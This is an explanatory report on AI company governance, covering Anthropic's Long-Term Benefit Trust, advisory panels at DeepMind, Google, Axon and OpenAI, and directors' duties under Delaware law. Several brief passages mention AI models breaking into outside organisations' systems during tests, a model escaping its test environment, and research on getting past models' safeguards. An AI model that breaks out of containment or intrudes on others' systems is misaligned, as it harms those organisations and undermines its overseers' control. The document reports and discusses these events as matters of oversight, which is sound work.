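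## How does Anthropic's trust choose and empower its outsiders?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but, unlike OpenAI's safety committee, has no vote on individual models. Nine people have served as trustees since 2023. Only one, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, clearly held a university post while serving.

### A share that elects directors

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Until then, Anthropic tested the legal design and looked for candidates. When it closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to create the trust's special stock, Class T. It also created a board seat for investors in that round and later ones. By November 2026, Class T consisted of one share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Who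 owns the company*.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes the original schedule. The trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Each step would follow either the passage of time or a fundraising milestone, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years.

The money arrived much faster than that. The charter set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, according to a definition quoted in a comment on AI Lab Watch's analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. AI Lab Watch dates the step to November 2024. Anthropic had wanted a gradual start partly to correct mistakes in an experimental design, but raising money so quickly cut the trial period from four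 years to about eighteen months.

### What trustees must do, and who can hold them to it

The trust is a "purpose trust", a Delaware legal form that serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's, so trustees have to weigh the company's profits as well as its public mission. This makes their task broader than that of OpenAI's committee members, who in that role owe a duty only to the mission. A trustee who wanted Anthropic to give up all its profits for a small gain in safety would probably be misusing the position.

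Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They mention no such right for the public or a state attorney general. So the people who can take the trustees to court are mostly the ones the trust is supposed to restrain, and stockholders seem more likely to complain that the trustees neglected money than that they neglected safety. At OpenAI, two attorneys general can go to court on the public's behalf, though they may struggle to find out when they should.

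On paper, the trustees have good access to information. They can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic may refuse, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid expense or effort clearly disproportionate to the benefit. They also receive advance notice of certain board actions, which gives them time to object or replace directors but does not let them veto the action. The published accounts do not list the actions that require notice.

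Trustees also appear to get information informally. The business reporter Cory Weinberg cites a person familiar with the matter who said trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. If so, they hear much of what a board observer would, and unlike an observer, they can dismiss directors.

### Appointment and pay

Anthropic's board spent a year searching for and interviewing the first five trustees. The trustees choose their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but don't need their agreement. Trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues explain as a way for them to re-evaluate one another often. The short term makes it easy to drop a trustee who neglects the work or one who irritates the others, so a lone dissenter has less security than a tenured professor is used to.

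Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair gets another $25,000, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Inside pay packages*. Their pay cannot depend on Anthropic's profits or actions, and they are not allowed to buy or hold its shares. Under a policy Anthropic adopted in September 2026, directors from outside management will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock. A trustee earns about as much as a director but doesn't gain from a higher share price. Still, the pay is high for work that people do alongside another job, and it gives trustees a reason to want another term.

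Anthropic paid the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Fees for five trustees would come to about $1.5 million over that period, so most of the money must have been for something else. If the rest pays for staff, lawyers or technical advisers who answer to the trustees, the trust has a resource that critics could not find at OpenAI's nonprofit.

The ban on shares does not remove every financial tie. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, will also be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has promised 5% of its shares. At the valuations of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in press reports, that stake would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion. Shah would not own any of it, but he would help run a charity whose budget depends on Anthropic's share price while chairing a trust that is supposed to keep the company from putting that price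 first. OpenAI's nonprofit directors have a similar conflict.

### The nine trustees

The table draws on Anthropic's announcements and, for the first two departures, on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post from 2024.

| Trustee | Main post on joining | Served | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 to present | |
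| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND (think tank) | 2023 to early 2024 at the latest | Possible conflict of interest, or the appearance of one |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center (nonprofit) | 2023 to spring 2024 at the latest | Joined the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action (charity) | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
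| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US (charity) | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security (think tank) | 2025 to present | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (think tank) | January to August 2026 | Became an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished Fellow, Brookings Institution (think tank) | July 2026 to present | |
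| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and of astronomy, Harvard University | October 2026 to present | |

Cuéllar might count as a second academic. When he joined the trust, Anthropic said he would leave the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026 and return to Stanford University to lead its Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and the Knight-Hennessy Scholars Program. He did leave Carnegie that month, but by August he had accepted the job at Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. If he took up the Stanford posts, he could have held them while serving on the trust for only a few weeks.

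More than two years passed between Christiano's seat on the trust and his seat on OpenAI's board.

According to the 2024 post, Matheny and Christiano were the two AI safety experts among the first trustees. Its author thought it "maybe quite concerning" if the trust did not replace them with other AI safety experts. The trust has since chosen specialists in national security, law, economics and physics. Cuéllar came closest to being an AI safety expert, because he had co-led a study of frontier AI that informed SB 53, California's AI safety law, but he now works for Anthropic. It still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, but none of the four current trustees is known as an AI safety researcher.

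Anthropic argues for a broader trust on the grounds that AI will affect global health, international security and society as a whole, so AI specialists would also miss important consequences. That is a good reason to include people like Bernanke and Fontaine, but a weaker one for having nobody from the field that studies how models go wrong, especially since the trust has had a vacancy for most of its existence.

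Public records indicate that the trust has had fewer than five members since at least early 2024. It had only three from spring 2024 until Fontaine joined, from January to July 2026, and from August to October 2026. Kahn reports that Stubbs filled one of two empty seats. Anthropic has not published the trust's voting rules, but if a simple majority decides, two people could have chosen most of the company's directors during those periods.

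### The directors they have chosen

Shah says the trust appointed Jay Kreps, who co-founded the software company Confluent and joined Anthropic's board in 2024. The trust appointed Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. In Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah attributes the choice to Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, followed in April 2026.

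Chris Liddell, a former White House official who joined the board in early 2026, is presumably the fourth director the trust elected. The board has seven seats, and the other three directors are Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investor, so the trust's picks are a majority only if it elected Liddell.

On that count, the trust took about seventeen months to use the power it gained in November 2024. It had one known appointee on the board then and did not reach a majority until Narasimhan joined. The trustees may have been waiting for the right candidates, and a company growing this fast had good reason to choose directors carefully. But during those months, Anthropic could say that an outside body had the right to control its board, even though that body's appointees were still a minority.

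None of the four is an academic or an AI safety researcher. Anthropic said Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the most heavily regulated industries. This experience is relevant to AI safety because a drug company, like an AI company, must decide whether test evidence is good enough to put a potentially harmful product on sale. Narasimhan and Liddell form the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust influences any particular model mainly through them.

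### Choosing the people who decide

Kolter has to understand a test result well enough to vote on it, while a trustee has to judge whether Narasimhan would understand it and, if it worried him, stand up to the chief executive. An experienced dean or central banker may be very good at this kind of judgement. The trustees can also change who will make hundreds of later decisions, which OpenAI's committee cannot do. But they learn whether they chose well only after the directors have decided.

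Anthropic's own example of the trust's work fits this division, since it did not expect trustees to evaluate models themselves. It wrote in 2023 that the trust could make sure the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, rather than prioritize "being the first to market above all other objectives".

The trust was involved in several events in 2026, but the trustees' part in them is mostly private. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it decides what safeguards its models need. The earlier policy required the board to consult the trust about changes. Neither Anthropic nor the trust appears to have published what the trustees advised or whether they agreed with one another. The trust was also unusually weak at the time, because Bahl and Robinson had just left, Cuéllar had been a trustee for about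 a month, and Narasimhan had not yet joined the board.

Even less is known about the incidents that Anthropic disclosed later in the year, in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The trustees' right to notice applies to board actions, so it probably did not cover a failed test. Once they heard of a problem, they could have used their broader right to ask for information. It isn't known whether they did so, or whether they heard before the public.

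The trustees probably had a more direct role in the plans for a share offering. Anthropic (2026) filed its first confidential draft on 1 June. The new share structure required changes to the charter, and any change that materially alters the trust's rights must go through one of the amendment procedures that Morley and colleagues describe. The trustees and stockholders can agree to it together, or a supermajority of stockholders can approve it without the trustees. The trustees and directors could also approve it until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, but that procedure had lapsed by 2026. Either the trustees consented to any such change, then, or a supermajority of stockholders imposed it. Consent seems far more likely, but Anthropic has not described how the trustees weighed the new structure.

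### Who can overrule the trust?

Critics object mainly that a supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without its consent. The 2024 post argues that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Anthropic had published neither the size of the required majority nor the trust agreement. If a few large investors could reach that threshold together, the trustees would have to stay within limits those investors accepted.

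Anthropic calls the provision a "failsafe". It wanted the trust to withstand attempts to get round it when the stakes were high, but thought nobody gets such a design right the first time, so it made the required majority grow as the trust gained power. According to the 2024 post, Anthropic's representative also said that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and so could not count towards a supermajority. This addresses the two best-known investors but gives little information about the rest. When the charter became available, AI Lab Watch found the voting thresholds in it and nothing alarming. It called this a small improvement but said its concerns "all still stand in some form".

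*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried 2026), a paper by a Harvard law professor and a doctoral student, offers criticism from the opposite direction. It treats the failsafe as a "kill switch" that lets investors remove guardians who go wrong. The title refers to the ice-cream maker whose independent board fought a long public battle with its owner, Unilever. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper discusses. The argument explains why investors might insist on such a clause, but it also supports the critics' suspicion, because a guardian whom investors can dismiss will hesitate to cost them a great deal of money.

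The share offering changes who controls the company. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a summary of the filing, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Other employees hold Class E shares, which vote on a narrow set of issues. The Los Angeles Times complains in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. Their shares do carry votes, but the founders can outvote them on most matters.

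The founders cannot vote in elections for the trust's directors. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, much of the power over the trustees has passed from investors who care mainly about returns to the people the trust is supposed to check. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff would also have a formal vote, provided the founders sided with them.

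Anthropic's answer is that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Mowshowitz notes that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This should favour people less interested in getting rich. These are reasons to trust the founders and staff in general, but they help less if the trustees come to believe that the founders are taking too much risk, which is when an outside check would matter most.

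The arrangement ends if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks it still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He also expects the founders to keep control until well after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. The Standard adds that once the founders' shares are gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year.

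## What became of academic panels that could only advise?

Members of an advisory panel can only try to persuade managers, criticise the company publicly if their terms allow it, or leave. Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, the police-equipment maker Axon and OpenAI have set up such panels with academic members. Google closed its panel after nine days, and three-quarters of the members of Axon's panel resigned together.

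### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind started a health division in February 2016 to work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and recruited nine outsiders to review the division's conduct. The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) lists two professors among the nine, Donal O'Donoghue and Sir John Tooke. Julian Huppert, a scientist and former member of Parliament, chaired the panel.

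The reviewers had unusually generous terms. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company's formal response to their first report, says they could ask any question and explore any area. They met four times a year and agreed to publish an annual report, according to the Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel*. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, in comments to the Science Media Centre, praised the arrangement because the reviewers had their own budget and no non-disclosure agreements. But the budget was small. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* reports that DeepMind provided £50,000, the panel spent £59,315, and the reviewers worked unpaid.

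DeepMind did not control what the panel wrote. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, said he wrote his foreword to the first report before reading it, and that DeepMind had chosen people "who could be angry and critical" (Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*).

That report came out in July 2017, two days after Britain's data regulator found that DeepMind had handled the records of 1.6 million patients unlawfully. The reviewers agreed that DeepMind's original agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital, was unclear. But they found no evidence that anyone had breached a contract or data-sharing agreement, and they held the NHS ultimately responsible for any breach of the law, according to ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. Both findings can be true, since a company can keep to an agreement that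 was unlawful from the start. Still, anyone who relied on the panel alone would have thought the affair less serious. Even with their access, the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to patients' records, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*.

The reviewers raised more awkward questions in their second report. They questioned DeepMind's business model, its relationship with Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its potential to become a monopoly, according to Lovett, in *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) also included outside studies, including one by the firm Hu-tech on how well DeepMind's software suited its users. Huppert wrote in the foreword that the public's view of the technology giants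 had "shifted substantially" within a year, as quoted in BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018).

Alphabet then made the panel redundant by moving DeepMind's health team into Google, a change DeepMind announced in November 2018. The panel ended with the move. Its members had been free to criticise DeepMind Health but had no say in whether it continued to exist.

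### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The eight members included Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist who studies privacy; Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher then at the University of Bath; and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford. Controversy soon arose over two members from outside academia, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company.

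Members of Google's ATEAC would review the company's projects and plans and report on whether they violated its AI principles. Google's Kent Walker said in MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) that members could not veto a project, but that their reports would "help keep us honest". Bryson (2019) recalled in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that members were to spend a whole day at their first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition. She said that day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them, which implies a commitment of at most four days.

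The meeting never took place. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition for James's removal. They objected to her positions on immigrants and on gay and transgender people, according to AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019). Gibbens's appointment revived an older dispute about military uses of Google's AI. Acquisti withdrew within days, saying that this was not "the right forum for me to engage in this important work". DIGIT reported that Bryson was also unhappy about James's appointment and told the Telegraph she didn't think Google had "done a very good job", but that she intended to stay. Floridi also criticised the appointment publicly but did not resign.

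Time reported that Google closed the council on 4 April, saying it "can’t function as we wanted". In a note added to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Acquisti and Bryson both had doubts about the council. Acquisti declined an appointment he might have had to defend. Bryson stayed on and kept her chance to influence the face recognition policy until the council ended a few days later. Google's employees applied most of the pressure that ended it, but they did not change any product by doing so.

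### Axon's mass resignation

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, does not develop frontier AI, but its ethics board is the best available example of advisers leaving together. The board had 12 members with expertise in technology, policing and privacy. Its chair was Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University and founder of the university's Policing Project.

The board saw some of Axon's plans early and could publish its advice. In 2019 it publicly advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it. In the spring of 2022 the board considered a limited trial of drones carrying Tasers, for use where a drone might prevent a police shooting. It voted 8–4 against the trial, according to the members' statement quoted by AI News.

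A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones at possible targets such as schools, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as Axon's operating principles required. Smith argued that the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

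Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they had. They accepted that their role was only advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but this time they had "lost faith in Axon’s ability to be a responsible partner". Axon said the same day that it was halting the Taser drone project, Balsamo reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022).

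The resignations probably stopped Smith, since a vote and private pleading had failed, although public criticism of arming drones in schools may have been enough by itself. But their success was limited. By September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones, and nine of the people most likely to object had already left the board and could not resign in protest again.

### OpenAI's well-being council

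OpenAI created its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 to advise on how ChatGPT affects users' mental health. Four of the six people listed in OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) hold university posts: David Bickham at Harvard Medical School, Munmun De Choudhury at Georgia Tech, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary at Hunter College and David Mohr at Northwestern University. The others are Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist of a nonprofit concerned with AI and children, and Robert Ross, a paediatrician who formerly ran a health foundation.

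Members meet OpenAI's teams regularly, but the company's announcement gives them no right to see particular records or publish their advice, and does not mention pay. Some had already advised OpenAI informally, helping it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the message telling parents their child may be in distress. OpenAI said it would "remain responsible" for its decisions.

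The council's first known dispute with the company was over "adult mode", a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. In January 2026 OpenAI told the council it was going ahead despite members' earlier reservations. The members were unanimously opposed, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors could gain access. The second worry was well founded, because OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and roughly 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week.

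OpenAI first delayed the feature, citing other priorities, and in late March it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision partly to the advisers. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026), which summarises the same Financial Times report, mentions the concerns of employees and investors but not the council's. OpenAI also shut down its video app, Sora, that week, so it may have been dropping side projects for business reasons.

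OpenAI went ahead in January despite the council's unanimous objection. The public learned of the objection in March only because people familiar with the meeting described it to a reporter. The publicity may have helped, but the council had no right to it, so a member who wanted the same effect again would have to leak.

### Mathematicians who set their own terms

In September 2026 some mathematicians OpenAI had approached about an external advisory board chose to form an independent group instead. OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused the company of building on his work without credit, which OpenAI denies. Twenty-seven winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, then signed an open letter criticising how AI companies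 treat the field, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. They take no payment, publish their recommendations and offer advice to any AI company whose models affect mathematics. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides legal and technical support. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that he and his colleagues had signed nothing limiting what they could say publicly, apart from "obvious confidentiality requirements". He expected AI companies to spin whatever the group said, but thought mathematicians could hardly complain about the companies' conduct if they refused to explain how to do better.

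AGMAI's first task was to advise on a large batch of new results. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group called for prompt publication without marketing, and for details of the model, prompts and computing power used. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with estimates of the computing power used and the number of problems attempted, and said it had drawn on the group's advice, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

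But AGMAI had opened its recommendations by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring this central point. The blog post *Slopocalypse* claims that OpenAI "completely ignored" the recommendations. That is too strong, because OpenAI took advice about how to publish and disclosed some of what AGMAI had asked for, though it passed over the request to stop testing. OpenAI had obtained many of the results before AGMAI made that request, so it is fairer to judge the company on whether it stops now.

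AGMAI was free to criticise OpenAI, but it declined to say whether the company had complied and left the mathematical community to decide. This was the question the group was best placed to answer.

### What the panels could do

| Panel | Access | Publication | Members' pay | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health | Staff and technical systems | Annual reports, no non-disclosure agreements | None | Advice |
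| Google | Projects and plans, though it never met | Reports planned; unclear whether public | Unclear | Advice, no veto |
| Axon | Some plans before announcement | Public advice and statements | Unclear | Advice, with a duty on Axon to consult |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Regular meetings with staff | No announced right | Unclear | Advice |
| AGMAI | Discussions about planned releases | Publishes its recommendations | None | Advice to any AI company |

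Axon's case suggests that a panel able to publish and resign together can apply pressure that a lone director bound to secrecy cannot. It is harder for a company to attribute departures to personal reasons when nine people sign the same explanation than when one person leaves. But this is one case, and the other panels did only part of what Axon's did. DeepMind's reviewers published without resigning, and Acquisti left Google's council alone. A proper test would compare joint resignations, including any after which the company went ahead anyway, with cases where a single director quit.

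The effect of resigning may also depend on the subject of the dispute. An armed drone in a school is easy to picture, and a newspaper can explain the objection in one sentence. If advisers resigned because they thought the tests of a model's hacking ability were too easy, fewer people would understand the dispute, and the company could answer with technical detail that outsiders cannot check. A director with a vote is more useful than an adviser in such a case.

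### Designing a better panel

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. The paper sets out options for each and discusses how they affect the board's ability to reduce risk, so it works better as a checklist than as a pass-or-fail standard.

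DeepMind's reviewers did best on responsibilities and resources, with a defined subject, a regular timetable and money to spend. Google's council, by contrast, would have no set agenda, according to Walker. Google also handled membership badly, announcing the council without first checking whether its staff and the other members would accept everyone on it. Axon's board had a formal way of deciding, though neither its decisions nor those of the other panels were binding. Its recorded 8–4 vote later let members prove that they had warned the company.

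Legal structure was the weakest point of all four company panels. Each depended on the company that created it, and even DeepMind's reviewers, who had a budget and were free to publish, had no protection when Alphabet reorganised the business. AGMAI is based outside OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot close it, though it can ignore its advice.

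## What may a professor say in public while serving as a director?

The mathematicians in AGMAI signed almost nothing that limits what they may say about OpenAI. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have much less freedom because, as directors of the OpenAI Foundation, they must keep the organisation's secrets. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, still allows directors to express opinions, including critical ones. But a professor on a board can often publish only her conclusions, without the evidence that scholars usually publish with them.

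### Care, loyalty and oversight

Delaware courts presume that directors have acted with care and loyalty, so anyone who sues a director has to prove otherwise. A corporation's charter may excuse its directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for breaches of the duty of loyalty. Courts treat the misuse of board information as disloyalty, so a director who leaks it cannot rely on the charter for protection.

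Loyalty also includes a duty of oversight, usually called the Caremark duty after a 1996 decision about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Plaintiffs rarely win these cases because they have to show bad faith, not just poor oversight.

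The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened the duty in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019). Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject. The court let a stockholder's claim against the directors proceed because food safety was central to the company's business and the board had apparently made no effort to monitor it.

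Control over dangerous models during testing seems just as central to an AI company. A director who takes Marchand seriously will ask how the company contains its tests, make sure the minutes record the answer, and follow up. She can do all this in private. The Caremark duty neither requires her to warn the public nor gives her the right to, so Kolter could be fully meeting it without outsiders seeing any sign of it.

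Directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its mission. The Delaware Supreme Court held in Oberly v. Kirby (1991) that the people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. A director of the OpenAI Foundation could therefore argue that a public warning was loyal even if it cost OpenAI sales, provided it helped make AI safe. No court seems to have decided such a case. The argument is fairly strong for an opinion but much weaker for a leak, because the mission depends on employees being willing to tell the safety committee about problems. A leaked account of how a model escaped its test environment could also help an attacker.

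### When dissent becomes disloyalty

The most detailed discussion of what a dissenting director may say is in *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (2012), a case about a small company that made materials to protect electronics from static. Vice Chancellor Noble of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, had to decide whether Simon Michael, a director, had been disloyal. Michael thought the chief executive was overpaid and had too much control of the board, and he wanted another seat for investors like himself.

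Shocking Technologies was short of money, and the manufacturer Littelfuse was the only remaining investor likely to provide it. Michael told a Littelfuse executive that there was nobody else, and encouraged him to use this "leverage" to demand better terms or a board seat. Michael hoped that a shortage of cash would force the chief executive to give way. Noble ruled that Michael had breached his duty of loyalty by revealing a secret to the other side in a negotiation and putting the company's survival at risk, even if he sincerely believed the company would be better run as a result.

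Michael had also openly attacked the company's management at a stockholders' meeting. The Littelfuse executive disliked the conflict and decided against a further investment that might have been worth $10 million to $15 million. Noble still did not consider the speech disloyal, because it was part of a legitimate debate among stockholders. A director can therefore criticize management openly without breaching her duty, even if the criticism costs the company a great deal of money.

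Noble wrote that a majority may not "muzzle" a colleague because it dislikes what she says, and that criticising the majority is not the same as criticising the corporation or its mission. A dissenting director has considerable freedom to challenge decisions and share her concerns with other stockholders. However, disagreement does not generally entitle her to release confidential information.

The company won no damages because Littelfuse invested $3 million anyway and later added $10 million. Noble also refused to make Michael pay the company's legal fees, partly because a majority could use the threat of having to pay them to intimidate an inconvenient director. But Michael still had to go through a trial, which would be enough to deter many professors.

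The decision is an uncertain guide. The Court of Chancery vacated it in May 2015, so it no longer binds anyone, though its reasoning remains useful. Michael's secret also had nothing to do with misconduct, which limits the decision's value as a precedent, as the law firm Morris James pointed out in *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty*. A director who revealed that managers had hidden a dangerous test result would have a better defence than Michael did, particularly if she told a regulator rather than a competitor.

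### Whom a director may tell

A more recent case concerned Illumina, which makes tools for reading DNA. Andrew Teno, an employee of the investor Carl Icahn, joined its board in 2023 and passed confidential legal advice to Icahn's companies, which used it in a lawsuit against other directors. In January 2024, in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*, Vice Chancellor Fioravanti ordered that the passages based on that advice be removed from the complaint.

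Fioravanti's opinion shows that directors have a much broader right to see company information than to share it. They have "essentially unfettered" access to the company's information, including its lawyers' advice. A board can restrict this access if a prior agreement allows it, if the board openly gives the matter to a special committee, or if the director has become the company's adversary. The courts have set no clear general rule on what a director may pass on, but they have allowed directors to share information with a stockholder in two situations. The first is when the stockholder had a contractual right or enough votes to put the director on the board. The second is when the director also ran the stockholder or owed it fiduciary duties. In the second situation, the judges reason that a person with "only one brain" cannot separate what she knows as a director from what she knows in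 her other role.

Teno met neither condition. Icahn's companies had nominated him but owned only about 1.4% of Illumina, and working for them was not enough. He had also agreed to a code of conduct that barred him from sharing Illumina's confidential information "except as required for the proper performance of your duties".

By the same reasoning, a university could not claim a professor's board papers merely because it employed her, and she could not show them to colleagues in her department. She also could not collect records for a research paper, because she is given access to do her job as a director. But she may get help examining the records. If Kolter wanted an independent expert to check a test result with him, the case law Fioravanti cites would support the request, although OpenAI could object to an expert with a conflict of interest.

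Noble assumed that a dissenting director could take her concerns to the stockholders, who can vote directors out. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so the closest equivalent for a director of the OpenAI Foundation is the attorney general. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. This gives a director some protection for reporting illegal conduct, but not for reporting a lawful launch that she considers reckless.

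### What academic freedom covers

Academic freedom mainly protects scholars from their own universities. The American Association of University Professors' 1940 statement of principles holds that professors who speak as citizens should be free from institutional censorship or discipline, but it doesn't bind a company whose board a professor joins. Georgetown could therefore defend Helen Toner's right to publish without being able to protect her seat on OpenAI's board.

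In practice, what a director may say publicly depends on where the information came from. Kolter can publish a new way to get past language models' safeguards, including OpenAI's, if he used only what any researcher could obtain. He can say that companies should monitor every hacking test, and since August 2026 he can add that OpenAI did not, because OpenAI has published that fact. He would need permission to reveal which models his committee delayed.

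A remark such as "I would not have released this model" is harder to classify. It expresses an opinion, but if Kolter made it after a launch, listeners would reasonably conclude that the committee had outvoted him. Even a general remark about testing can sound like a hint when the speaker has just come from a board meeting. A cautious director will therefore say less than the law allows, and probably least about the company she serves.

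### Toner's "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023, while she was an OpenAI director, Toner published "Decoding Intentions" with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper aimed to help policymakers judge what governments and companies intend to do with AI, according to the executive summary published by CSET, the Georgetown policy centre where she worked. "Decoding Intentions" focuses on costly signals, meaning statements or actions that will harm the sender if it does not follow through. It distinguishes these signals by when the sender bears the loss. Breaking a public promise damages the sender's reputation, for example, while other signals require the sender to give something up at the start or in later instalments.

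Two of the three case studies were about governments. The third, on companies that release large language models, compared OpenAI with Anthropic. The authors credited OpenAI for publishing a system card, which described GPT-4's risks, alongside the model. They treated the card as a costly signal of concern for safety, but also listed criticisms of how OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote that Anthropic, by holding back Claude until a competitor had released a similar chatbot, had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

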